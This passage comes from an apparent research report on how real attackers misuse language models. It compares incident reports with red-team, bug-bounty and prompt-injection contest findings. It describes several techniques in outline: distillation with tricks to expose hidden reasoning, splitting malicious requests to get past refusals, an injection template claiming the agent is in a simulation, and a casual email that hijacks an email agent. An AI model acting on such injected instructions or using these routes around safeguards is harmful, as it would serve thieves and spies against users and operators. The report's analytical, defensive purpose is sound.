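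OpenAI describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements led the men to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. Workers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. They told one victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah, which is about $1,200 at roughly 16,500 rupiah to the dollar, though OpenAI gives the figure as $12,000. The scammers had to pay for advertising and staff, and they lost their accounts when OpenAI found them.

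Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, with a prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The busiest day had nearly 3 million, from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba gained training data for its Qwen models, but doesn't estimate what the campaign cost.

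### Attacks on the model and attacks around it

Apart from the distillers, the attackers in these cases had little interest in defeating a model for its own sake. They used models to do their work and stole keys to get access. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide among the owner's normal traffic. Storm-2139, the group Microsoft sued, had built a business on the same kind of theft. In every case Anthropic describes, the keys came from its customers' systems rather than its own.

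Google (2026) reported a similar division in February. It had seen no direct attacks on advanced models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced and often state-backed hackers, but it had seen frequent attempts by private companies to extract models. The two differ because spies can get military files from email accounts, while a rival AI company wants the model's own abilities and has to get them from its answers.

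Even the distillers often worked around a protection instead of breaking it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated conversations, rather than breaking the encryption or entering a database, to expose reasoning that the company normally hides. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, saved the coded references that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

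Attackers also tend to prefer ordinary access outside AI. Microsoft (2026) finds that they increasingly exploit the identities, systems and services that organisations already trust. A company that spends its whole security budget on making its chatbot refuse bad requests may therefore be neglecting a more likely attack, the theft of an access key that its programmers left in a public file.

### Motives

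The best figures on motive cover cyberattacks in general. According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), at least 52 per cent of attacks with known motives involved extortion or ransomware, and 4 per cent aimed only at espionage. Ransom demands make motives easier to establish, so these figures probably understate espionage. But even if Microsoft detected every extortion attack, espionage would be equally common only if Microsoft missed 12 of every 13 espionage attacks.

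The AI companies' reports also include plenty of misuse for profit. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to another Cambodian operation, which ran romance frauds, fake investments and bogus police scams. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps on which most of the people were characters played by Claude. In two weeks in April, the apps sent about 2.4 million messages from some 4,700 of these characters to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to keep talking.

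State-linked cases fit the motive prediction less well. Some involved weapons development. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. It was also developing a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Russian freelancers used Claude for a swarm of attack drones whose software could pick out a person as a target and order a detonation without human approval. Anthropic believes the freelancers were not a state body, although they claimed to have state funding.

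Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research with possible military uses. It treats them as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its access rules, not as a sign that a biological attack is imminent. In 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These cases show that some attempts do aim at the worst possible harm when a state or armed group is willing to pay for the work. They don't refute a prediction that such attempts will be few, because Anthropic selected the cases for being unusual.

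Influence operations are harder to classify. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises two that OpenAI disclosed in October. The Russian operators ran a front think tank in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and the Iranians placed almost 100 articles under false names. It would be better to count state propaganda separately from promotion, which is an ordinary aim, because a category that covers both a kettle seller and a foreign intelligence service makes the prediction very hard to refute. Commercial propaganda fits more easily under promotion. Anthropic reports that a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with articles in some 20 languages, and changed its politics to suit whoever was paying.

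### Old techniques and new ones

Most of the sources agree that attackers mainly do familiar things faster. OpenAI (2025) described them as people who "bolt AI onto old playbooks". John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, similarly said in November 2026 that attackers were mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but faster and at greater scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

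The banned accounts partly support this view. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques, and how often people used them, changed little over the year. Sixty-seven per cent of the accounts had used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The median account used 16 techniques in each half of the year.

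However, this measure would miss one of the most important changes, because it would count a new way of combining old techniques as reuse. ATT&CK lists individual techniques and has no entry for an AI agent that chooses and carries out a series of them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators had connected Claude to freely available security-testing tools and let it run much of the attack. The campaign broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It received the highest possible risk score, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many techniques as its 30.

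That way of working also spread quickly. By August 2026, Anthropic had found it among spies, criminals and activists in a growing number of countries, some using systems they had built and others using free ones they had downloaded. Google independently found a tool based on one of the same free systems scanning organisations across Asia. The spread took nine months, which is longer than the few weeks that would have clearly contradicted the reuse prediction, but still fairly quick.

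Allodi and colleagues' model of work-averse attackers offers an explanation. Switching to a new attack takes almost no effort when a free program automates most of it, so even a work-averse attacker has little reason to wait. The prediction that new research attacks will spread slowly should therefore apply only to attacks that each user would have to rebuild from a paper. Once somebody packages one as a free tool, a forecaster should expect it to spread within months.

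Two cases involving new software flaws are a more direct problem for Allodi and colleagues' model, which is about individual exploits. The political activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, to take over at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. Anthropic's statement that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique is true only of broad categories. Breaking into a website through a software flaw is an old technique, but these attackers were using, or preparing to use, new flaws.

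Google has described two more examples. In one, an attacker planned a wide-scale attack on a previously unknown flaw, using an exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. In the other, researchers found a system called exploit_agent that read newly released software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and tried to attack computers whose owners had not yet installed them. A flaw that its maker has just fixed is "known" in Hultquist's sense, but an attacker who exploits it within hours is not waiting for an old exploit to stop being useful before trying a new one.

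Distillers tried many attacks, then repeatedly used the ones that worked. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Thousands of failed attempts can be worthwhile for a lab that expects to collect millions of answers, but not for a teenager who wants one forbidden story.

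Some offenders needed no special technique, so counts of jailbreak attempts will miss their misuse. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and the model stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

### Easy routes to chosen targets

An AI key left in public code meets all three conditions of the opportunity prediction. Anyone can reach it, it is worth money, and its owner may not be monitoring how much computing it is used for. The extortionists' search of 1.8 million apps shows how widely some attackers will search for such openings when they can automate the work. After the search, people still decided which victims to pursue and how to make money from them, which is the kind of selection Herley's model implies.

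The Russian spies instead chose Ukrainian officials and drone makers because of who they were, and weaker security at an unrelated organisation would not have diverted them. Opportunity influenced their route, since hotel Wi-Fi companies were a way to reach guests whose own organisations were probably harder to attack. For state-linked groups, a forecaster should therefore start with the organisations that a government wants to spy on, and use the opportunity prediction to guess which suppliers the spies will go through.

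Incident reports alone can't confirm the prediction that exposed keys attract attempted attacks, because they list only the places where an attack happened. A researcher would also need to know how many companies had exposed keys and suffered no attack, since exposed keys might appear in many reports simply because many companies expose them.

### What blocked users did next

The reports contain several clear examples of displacement. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An Iranian developer of surveillance software found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests and had more success after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Both actors stayed with the same model and changed as little as possible, as the displacement prediction implies.

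In a third case, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same person later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The wider effort used locally run Chinese models, hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so the refusal was probably little more than an inconvenience.

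People don't always switch when a good substitute is available, though. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese groups that were using ChatGPT for propaganda about American technology, even though they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't determine why. ChatGPT may have written better English, or the groups may not yet have had a reason to switch.

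These cases can't show whether closing a route of attack makes some people give up, because those who do disappear from incident reports, as they do from forum discussions. The reports would look much the same whether one in ten blocked users persisted or nine in ten did.

### How the record distorts the mix

Several kinds of selection determine which attacks become published cases, and they favor different kinds of attack. The table uses invented figures for a year in which 1,000 criminal operations use language models, of which 800 are frauds, 150 are extortion and 50 are espionage. Each middle row shows the effect of one kind of selection on the original 1,000, and the last row shows the effect of all four applied independently.

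| What happens to the cases | Fraud | Extortion | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation becomes public | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Half of the extortion victims keep quiet | 86% | 8% | 5% |
| Four in five espionage operations escape detection | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Companies write up 1% of frauds, 10% of extortion and 40% of espionage | 19% | 35% | 47% |
| Filters stop 90% of frauds before anyone investigates | 29% | 54% | 18% |
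| All four | 7% | 61% | 33% |

Under these assumptions, fraud makes up 80 per cent of the operations and 7 per cent of the published cases. Espionage accounts for 1 to 47 per cent, depending on which selection applies. The real rates are unknown, but there is evidence for each of these selection pressures.

Victims and investigators both withhold details of attacks. According to Matthews, Google found data stolen from victims on the server that hosted exploit_agent, but did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. A company that pays a ransom has a reason not to disclose it, so a collection that depends on published reports will miss many of the most profitable attacks.

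Undetected attackers are probably more careful than the ones in the reports. Google could study exploit_agent because its operator had left the server exposed. The French-speaking extortionist also exposed a server and several passwords. The Russian operators in Latin America mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create propaganda. If they had written the reports themselves, OpenAI might not have discovered one of the most successful influence operations it has disrupted.

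Companies also have commercial and political reasons to report some cases rather than others. In *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting its own AI defence product. OpenAI's June report covered only two influence campaigns. Both were about American technology policy, and one was connected with false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement. Less topical campaigns with so little engagement might not have received a 14-page report.

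The distillation accusations are against competitors. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of the campaign it found to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic's separate and more detailed accusation makes the link more plausible, although Anthropic competes with Moonshot too. Commercial interest doesn't make any of these cases false, but it makes them more likely to be published than a routine fraud, which wouldn't embarrass a competitor or help sell security software.

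Successful defences keep some attacks out of incident reports. Google believes it may have prevented the wide-scale attack with the AI-built exploit by discovering the plan early. If it had blocked the attacker automatically, without an investigation, it might have had nothing to report. Microsoft was blocking about 4.5 million new malware attempts a day in 2025 (Strazdina, 2025, *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*), and hardly any of those can have led to a finding about motive. Anthropic's report includes only one case involving its most capable models, an instance of distillation. The company's safeguards may explain that, but restricted access to some of those models or attackers who avoided detection could also explain it.

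The unit of counting can also mislead. OpenAI identified more than 15,000 accounts in the distillation campaign, but The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported them as more than 15,000 users. A few people could be behind that many accounts, as Alibaba's alleged use of thousands of accounts shows. Counting accounts would make one distillation campaign look thousands of times as common as an extortion scheme run from a single account.

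A change in which accounts a study includes can look like a change in attackers' behaviour. Guru and colleagues report that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of their study to 56 per cent in the second. They think attackers are doing more hands-on work inside victims' networks, but say better detection may have contributed. Better filters could produce the same rise even if attackers had not changed. Suppose 33 of every 100 accounts were still medium risk or higher, but the filters stopped 41 of the other 67 before they had done enough to be classified. Of the 59 accounts left, 56 per cent would be medium risk or higher. Anthropic could test this explanation by publishing the number of accounts it banned in each half of the year but left out of the study.

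## How well red teams and bug bounties predict attacks

Companies pay people to attack their products before criminals do. Red teams do this as a job, bug bounties reward outsiders who report flaws, and public contests offer prizes for breaking a test system. This testing produces far more data than reports of real incidents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. But these testers choose their attacks according to their instructions, the rules and the prizes, so their choices may not help much in predicting what anyone else will try.

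### What each group looks for

A red team looks for any way to break the product it is testing. An attack counts as a finding if it succeeds once, whether or not anyone could make money from it. Bounty hunters look for unreported flaws that a programme will pay for. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes Google's rule as "first reporter wins". Criminals get their money from victims, and an old trick that still works earns them as much as a new one. Bounty reports will therefore contain few repeats even if criminals mostly reuse old techniques, so a wide variety of reported techniques is not evidence against the reuse prediction.

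Red-team findings also depend on the wording of the instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 190 of them about automated methods. Some exercises told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and split it into subcategories. The researchers then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model, which produced 100 attacks from each, and ran these against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

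Instructions that named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples did better, and those that defined the harm did worse. The evidence on level of detail is stronger because the researchers varied it within every set of instructions. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other differences between the texts.

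Feffer and colleagues conclude that the risks a red-teaming exercise covers are "a design decision rather than a discovery". If organizers tell testers to try to get the model's help with weapons, the findings will be about weapons, even if attackers want something else.

### Microsoft's case for simple attacks

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. It advises testers to start with the harm a product could do and work backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and the second use deserves more attention. It also advises testers to skip attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that can't decode base64, a way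 of encoding text, won't follow an instruction written in it.

Microsoft's red team starts from the damage to the victim, which is closer to crime science than starting from a list of techniques. But that damage may be much larger or smaller than the attacker's gain. The team also acts as ordinary users who run into failures by accident, so some of its findings involve no attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testers to try simple techniques first. Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal workings to calculate how to change an input so that the model produces the output the attacker wants. These attacks take a lot of computing and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Microsoft's team often did as well or better with basic methods. One model that could read images usually refused typed requests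 for illegal content, but often complied when the team overlaid the instructions on a picture. In another operation, the team used prompts in less common languages to find a product's internal functions. It then used an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. The team wrote all of these prompts by hand.

These operations are good evidence that simple attacks work. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that real adversaries are more likely to attempt simple attacks, but a red team's successes can't show that. They observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than the strings of characters that gradient methods produce, but otherwise they rely mostly on an older study of phishing.

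In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company that used machine learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The researchers examined 100 pages that had evaded it and found that the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

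The finding fits the reuse prediction, but the sample could have missed skilled attackers because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about. It would have excluded a phishing page if the attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that the page was safe. The data also predate ChatGPT, so they show how attackers approached an earlier kind of AI.

### What researchers assume about attackers

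In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry what outsiders could do to their systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks, such as poisoning (altering a model's training data) and model stealing (copying a model by sending it queries). Each attack was possible in at least some of the companies' systems, but research papers often assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than these companies allowed.

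The survey measured access, which affects whether an attack is feasible, but it couldn't show how many people with access would attack. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online communities. They excluded people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so the results apply better to companies that build their own models than to the applications considered here. Indirect prompt injection needs much less access than poisoning, since anyone can put up a web page or send an email. Research on that attack is more likely to exaggerate what attackers would gain than what they can reach.

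Collections of "real-world" attacks can include attacks carried out by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some of them, academics had attacked live systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a motive to do so. A forecaster who checks red-team findings against such a catalogue may be comparing them with other researchers' tests.

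### What bounty programmes pay for

Google and OpenAI both run bounties for flaws specific to AI. The terms in the table come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, OpenAI (2026) and, for OpenAI's top reward, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

| Term | Google's AI programme, October 2025 | OpenAI's safety programme, March 2026 |
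|---|---|---|
| Top reward | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | $7,500 |
| Pays for | Unauthorised actions, theft of sensitive data, help with phishing, model theft | Injections that hijack a user's agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls |
| Doesn't pay for | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks |
| Evidence required | A verified report that shows a clear risk | For injections, success at least half the time |

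Google doesn't pay people for merely making Gemini hallucinate or look stupid, according to heise's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*. A prompt injection qualifies for payment if, for example, the victim can't see it and it changes something in the victim's account. Attackers who want amusement may be common, but these rules give nobody a reason to report their attacks.

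Brown and Jaycox explain that Google left jailbreaks out of its bug bounty because a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and infinitely many jailbreaks may work on any model. None of these reasons depends on how often people attempt jailbreaks. Members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied discussed jailbreaks a great deal, so bounty data leave out one of the most popular attacks. OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks in occasional private campaigns, including ones on biological risks. If the motive prediction is right, those campaigns pay for the rarest kind of jailbreak attempt.

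OpenAI's 50 per cent rule also excludes many cheap, unreliable attacks that may be profitable because they reach so many targets. An injection that works once in a hundred tries wouldn't qualify, however many agents read it. The rule makes sense for repairs, because engineers need to reproduce a flaw to fix it. Brown and Jaycox say that when a reported attack doesn't work, Google's staff can't tell whether the report is wrong or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

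Bounty and red-team findings may also agree because one shaped the other. In Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, Google explains that it based its original 2023 bounty terms partly on the techniques its own red team considered most realistic. If bounty hunters then report those techniques, their reports don't independently confirm that the red team was right.

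### What bounty hunters have reported

In the first year or so of its AI rewards, Google received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led to a fix, which Brown and Jaycox say is similar to the rate across Google's bounty programmes.

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, where guests filed more than 70 reports on AI products and earned more than $400,000. That is roughly $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year. Google's products can't have become sixteen times more dangerous in a few months, so the increase probably reflects how the event was set up. Google invited skilled people, had them work on AI and paid them well for what they found.

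heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* puts Google's payments for AI flaws that year at $890,000, or about 5 per cent of the total. This share reflects Google's prices and exclusions as well as the number of flaws, so it can't be read as the share of attacks that will involve AI. The earlier heise report gave a total of just over $430,000 from the start of the AI rewards to October 2025. Unless the two figures count different things, Google paid out more in the three months after it launched the dedicated programme than in the two years before.

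The number of reports also depends on how easy they are to write. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software until 2027. The company said that automated submissions had risen significantly and "the vast majority" were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had already warned in March about a surge of AI-written reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Flaws in AI products go to a separate programme, so this surge is weak evidence about them, but it shows that reports can increase without a matching increase in danger.

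### Contests with thousands of attacks

Public contests come closer to measuring feasibility, because the organisers record failures as well as successes. One contest, LLMail-Inject, used a simulated assistant that reads and sends email. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. To succeed, an email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past the defences and make the model use its email tool with the right details. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and collected 461,640 attempts, including 208,095 unique prompts, from 839 participants (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025).

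The first phase had about 371,000 attempts, of which 362,000 reached the model. Detectors missed 180,000 of those. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails made the model call the tool, and 3,000 of them got every detail right, so 0.8 per cent of all attempts succeeded. Another 21,400 emails got every detail right but set off a detector, so a test of the model without its defences would have counted about eight times as many successes. Detected emails were also much more likely than undetected ones to make the model call the tool (19 per cent against 4 per cent), so wording that influences the model seems to be easier to detect.

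The second phase had stronger defences, and no participant beat all of them at once on GPT-4o-mini, the better protected of the two models. The organisers also blocked attacks from the first phase, along with close paraphrases. Participants had to invent new wordings, which partly explains the variety in this collection. A criminal, by contrast, can keep using an old wording until somebody blocks it.

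The newest contest with published results is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep its final answer from revealing the attack. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

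| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | 370,724 | About 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Agent contest of 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1,800,000 | Over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The last column divides successes by attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7 per cent for the 2025 contest, which must have been calculated another way. In the Arena, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8 per cent succeeded. A success rate quoted without defining an attempt could be off by a factor of four.

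In the 2025 contest, indirect injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent. But attackers won't necessarily prefer indirect injections, because these are of little use to people who want forbidden answers.

Gray Swan employs the lead researchers on the Arena study, and several of the others work for companies whose models were tested. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour or single out a company. Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a new three-week bounty for injections against agents as customers use them. Reflection, an AI company that published the report and is co-sponsoring the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Testing complete products should give a better idea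 of which attacks are feasible, but the prizes will still determine what people try.

### How the findings compare with real attacks

Participants and real attackers both reuse what works. One Arena participant submitted all 63 versions of the most widely successful template, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Khodayari and colleagues also found single operators behind large numbers of similar injections on the web. The Arena result is more striking because participants had good reason to look for something new.

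Contest attacks and real-world injections have very different aims. Organisers wrote the Arena's scenarios around stealing data, destroying it, taking over systems and making unwanted payments. Of the 15,387 injections in Khodayari and colleagues' search, 13 tried to obtain data, while thousands told scrapers to return nonsense or leave the content alone. Site owners interfere with scrapers without being paid to, but contest organisers have little reason to offer prizes for it.

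LLMail-Inject also includes a successful email that a search for familiar phrases would miss because it looks like an ordinary message between friends. A supposed colleague asked whether the reader had sent a confirmation he had requested earlier. He wanted it sent right away with "that cool tool" and promised pizza and beer as thanks. If criminals write this way, the phrase searches may have missed some of the attacks most likely to work.

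None of the contests involved stolen access keys, which appeared repeatedly in Anthropic's incident reports because a thief with a key doesn't need to deceive the model. A red team that tests only the model won't find this attack, which is one reason Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing whole systems.

Publication alone is a poor predictor of whether an attack will later be used. In 2025 Microsoft publicly catalogued a flaw in its Copilot assistant (CVE-2025-32711) that let a prompt injection in an email expose information. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite the flaw as proof that their contest was realistic. None of the forum studies, web scans or incident reports discussed earlier describes anyone using it against a victim. But web scans don't cover email, and victims may not notice that information was stolen, so this is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

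Criminals eventually adopted the broader technique that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, planting instructions for a model to read (prompt injection). By 2026, Zscaler had found websites with instructions for agents to send cryptocurrency, and Anthropic had found attackers using injections to steal access keys. The technique had been feasible for about three years by then. Companies gave more agents access to money and valuable accounts during that time, which plausibly explains the delay, but we can't confirm that from one case. A better study would take every injection flaw published in a given year and count how many of them criminals used, as VulnCheck does for ordinary software.

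### What a success rate can tell a forecaster

If A is the number of attempts on a product in a year and s is the share that succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is

S = A × s

Red teams and contests provide evidence about s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not about how many attempts a product will attract. In the Arena, s was 17 times higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose one company uses Gemini in a toy chatbot and another uses Claude in an agent that pays invoices. If the agent attracts 17 times as many attempts as the chatbot, both will have the same number of successful attacks. If it attracts 100 times as many, there will be about six times as many successful attacks on the agent as on the chatbot.

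Even s needs adjusting before a forecaster can use it. Participants in the Arena could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find this out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, and say the rates don't represent how often real attacks happen.

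Some attackers could do better than the average, though, because it includes thousands of poor attempts. The researchers later retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The attacks worked 2.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and about half the time on the two weakest models. These rates may be the better guide to feasibility, since they are closer to what someone with a collection of proven attacks could achieve.

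An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Unless the attempts were concentrated in certain scenarios, the successes must have been, so a company can't assume that the average applies to its own product.

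Contests can provide indirect evidence about A by measuring effort. In LLMail-Inject, teams that eventually beat a simple text classifier made an average of 89 attempts before their first success, compared with 506 for teams that beat a language model acting as judge. At five minutes per attempt, that is about 7 hours compared with 42. The stronger defence might well discourage someone attacking for fun. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort, especially for the harder defence. Contest participants also learned which steps had worked, while someone who sends an injection to a stranger's assistant usually gets no feedback.

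A forecaster can use such figures to estimate how much effort and money an attack takes. They need other sources to estimate what an attacker would gain, how many people want it and what easier ways they have to get it. Of the three stages that Goldstein and Sastry describe, contests cover plausibility and performance but not observed use.

### When AI runs the tests and the attacks

Red teams may predict attacks better in future, because testers and attackers may soon use the same methods. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 study successful attacks from their contest, describe the techniques and write 500 new prompts. Without refinement, 90 of them worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The contest's data are public, so a criminal could do the same. Anthropic's incident reports describe attackers who already connect models to free security-testing tools and let the models do much of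 the work. If both sides run similar programs against similar products, the flaws that a red team finds may be the ones that attackers find soon afterwards.

This argument is fairly convincing for techniques. It also weakens the reuse prediction, because an attacker who can generate new injections for a few dollars has less reason to keep an old one. But it is much less convincing for targets and aims, because the person running an automated attack program chooses them, and a thief will tell it to look for money. Feffer and colleagues' automated attacks all concerned the three kinds of harm the researchers had chosen, and the patterns were similar when they used a more advanced model.

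Red teams could also give an automated attacker a budget, several imitation products to choose from and a simulated way to cash out, then score it by profit instead of success rate. Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark already scores agents by the value of what they steal. This test would show which products are worth robbing at current prices, and red teams could repeat it for each new model. It would still leave out people who attack for fun, to annoy scrapers or on behalf of a government, and it would rely on the assumption that thieves have as much information about the products as the automated attacker has. Researchers could check that assumption by putting the same imitation products online as decoys and seeing which ones real attackers choose.

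## Ranking threats by feasibility, payoff or expected loss

A company that runs a language-model product can rank threats by how likely an attack is to work, how much attackers gain from it, or how much the company expects to lose to it in a year. These rankings can differ widely, and since no company can fix everything, the one it chooses affects which attacks it will be ready for.

### The case for feasibility

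A company can measure how feasible an attack is before it releases a product. A red team can run the attack a thousand times and report how often it worked, but any estimate of how many people will try it is partly a guess. Testing also finds flaws that no attacker has noticed, while they are still easy to fix.

Attackers also adapt. Last year's attempts targeted the products available then, and a rarely used attack can spread within months once somebody turns it into a free tool. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* is mostly sceptical about attacks on models, but concedes that they will eventually become the easiest way in if a company improves only its ordinary security. If defenders can't predict which attacks will come next, they have a good reason to fix any vulnerability they find.

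Ranking threats by feasibility is limited because far too many attacks are feasible. It also ignores how much harm a successful attack would do.

### The case for attacker payoff

Ranking threats by payoff shortens the list, because people rarely attempt an attack that gains them nothing, or use a difficult method when an easier one would achieve the same thing. For example, researchers have shown that small changes to a medical image can make a model detect cancer where there is none. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* points out that anyone with enough access to do this could more easily alter the patient's record.

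Payoff can also give early warning of attacks. When companies let more agents spend money, stealing from agents becomes more profitable, even before anyone has recorded a theft.

But payoffs change, so forecasts based on them go out of date. In 2023 the same researchers thought it unrealistic that anyone would steal a model by querying it, because building one would be easier. Copying a translation service with more than 100 languages would have meant repeating the attack over 5,000 times. Three years later, Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying Claude this way on a huge scale. The effort was evidently worthwhile once the model was valuable enough and the copying was automated.

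Attacker payoff helps predict how many people will try an attack, but it also leaves out the victim's loss, which measures how much a successful attack matters. The two amounts can be very different. An attacker can spend almost nothing to send a request that sets off a long chain of reasoning, searches and retries. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that one request can turn into hundreds of operations. The system's owner pays for all of them, while a prankster gains only some amusement. By contrast, a job applicant whose hidden text wins an interview, and then a well-paid job, may gain far more than the employer loses.

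### Expected loss

Expected loss combines the number of attempts with the harm they do:

L = A × s × ℓ

As before, A is the number of attempts in the year, s is the share that succeed, and ℓ is the victim's average loss per success. Attacker payoff isn't in the formula, but it affects A. The figures below are invented and cover one company for one year.

| Threat | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
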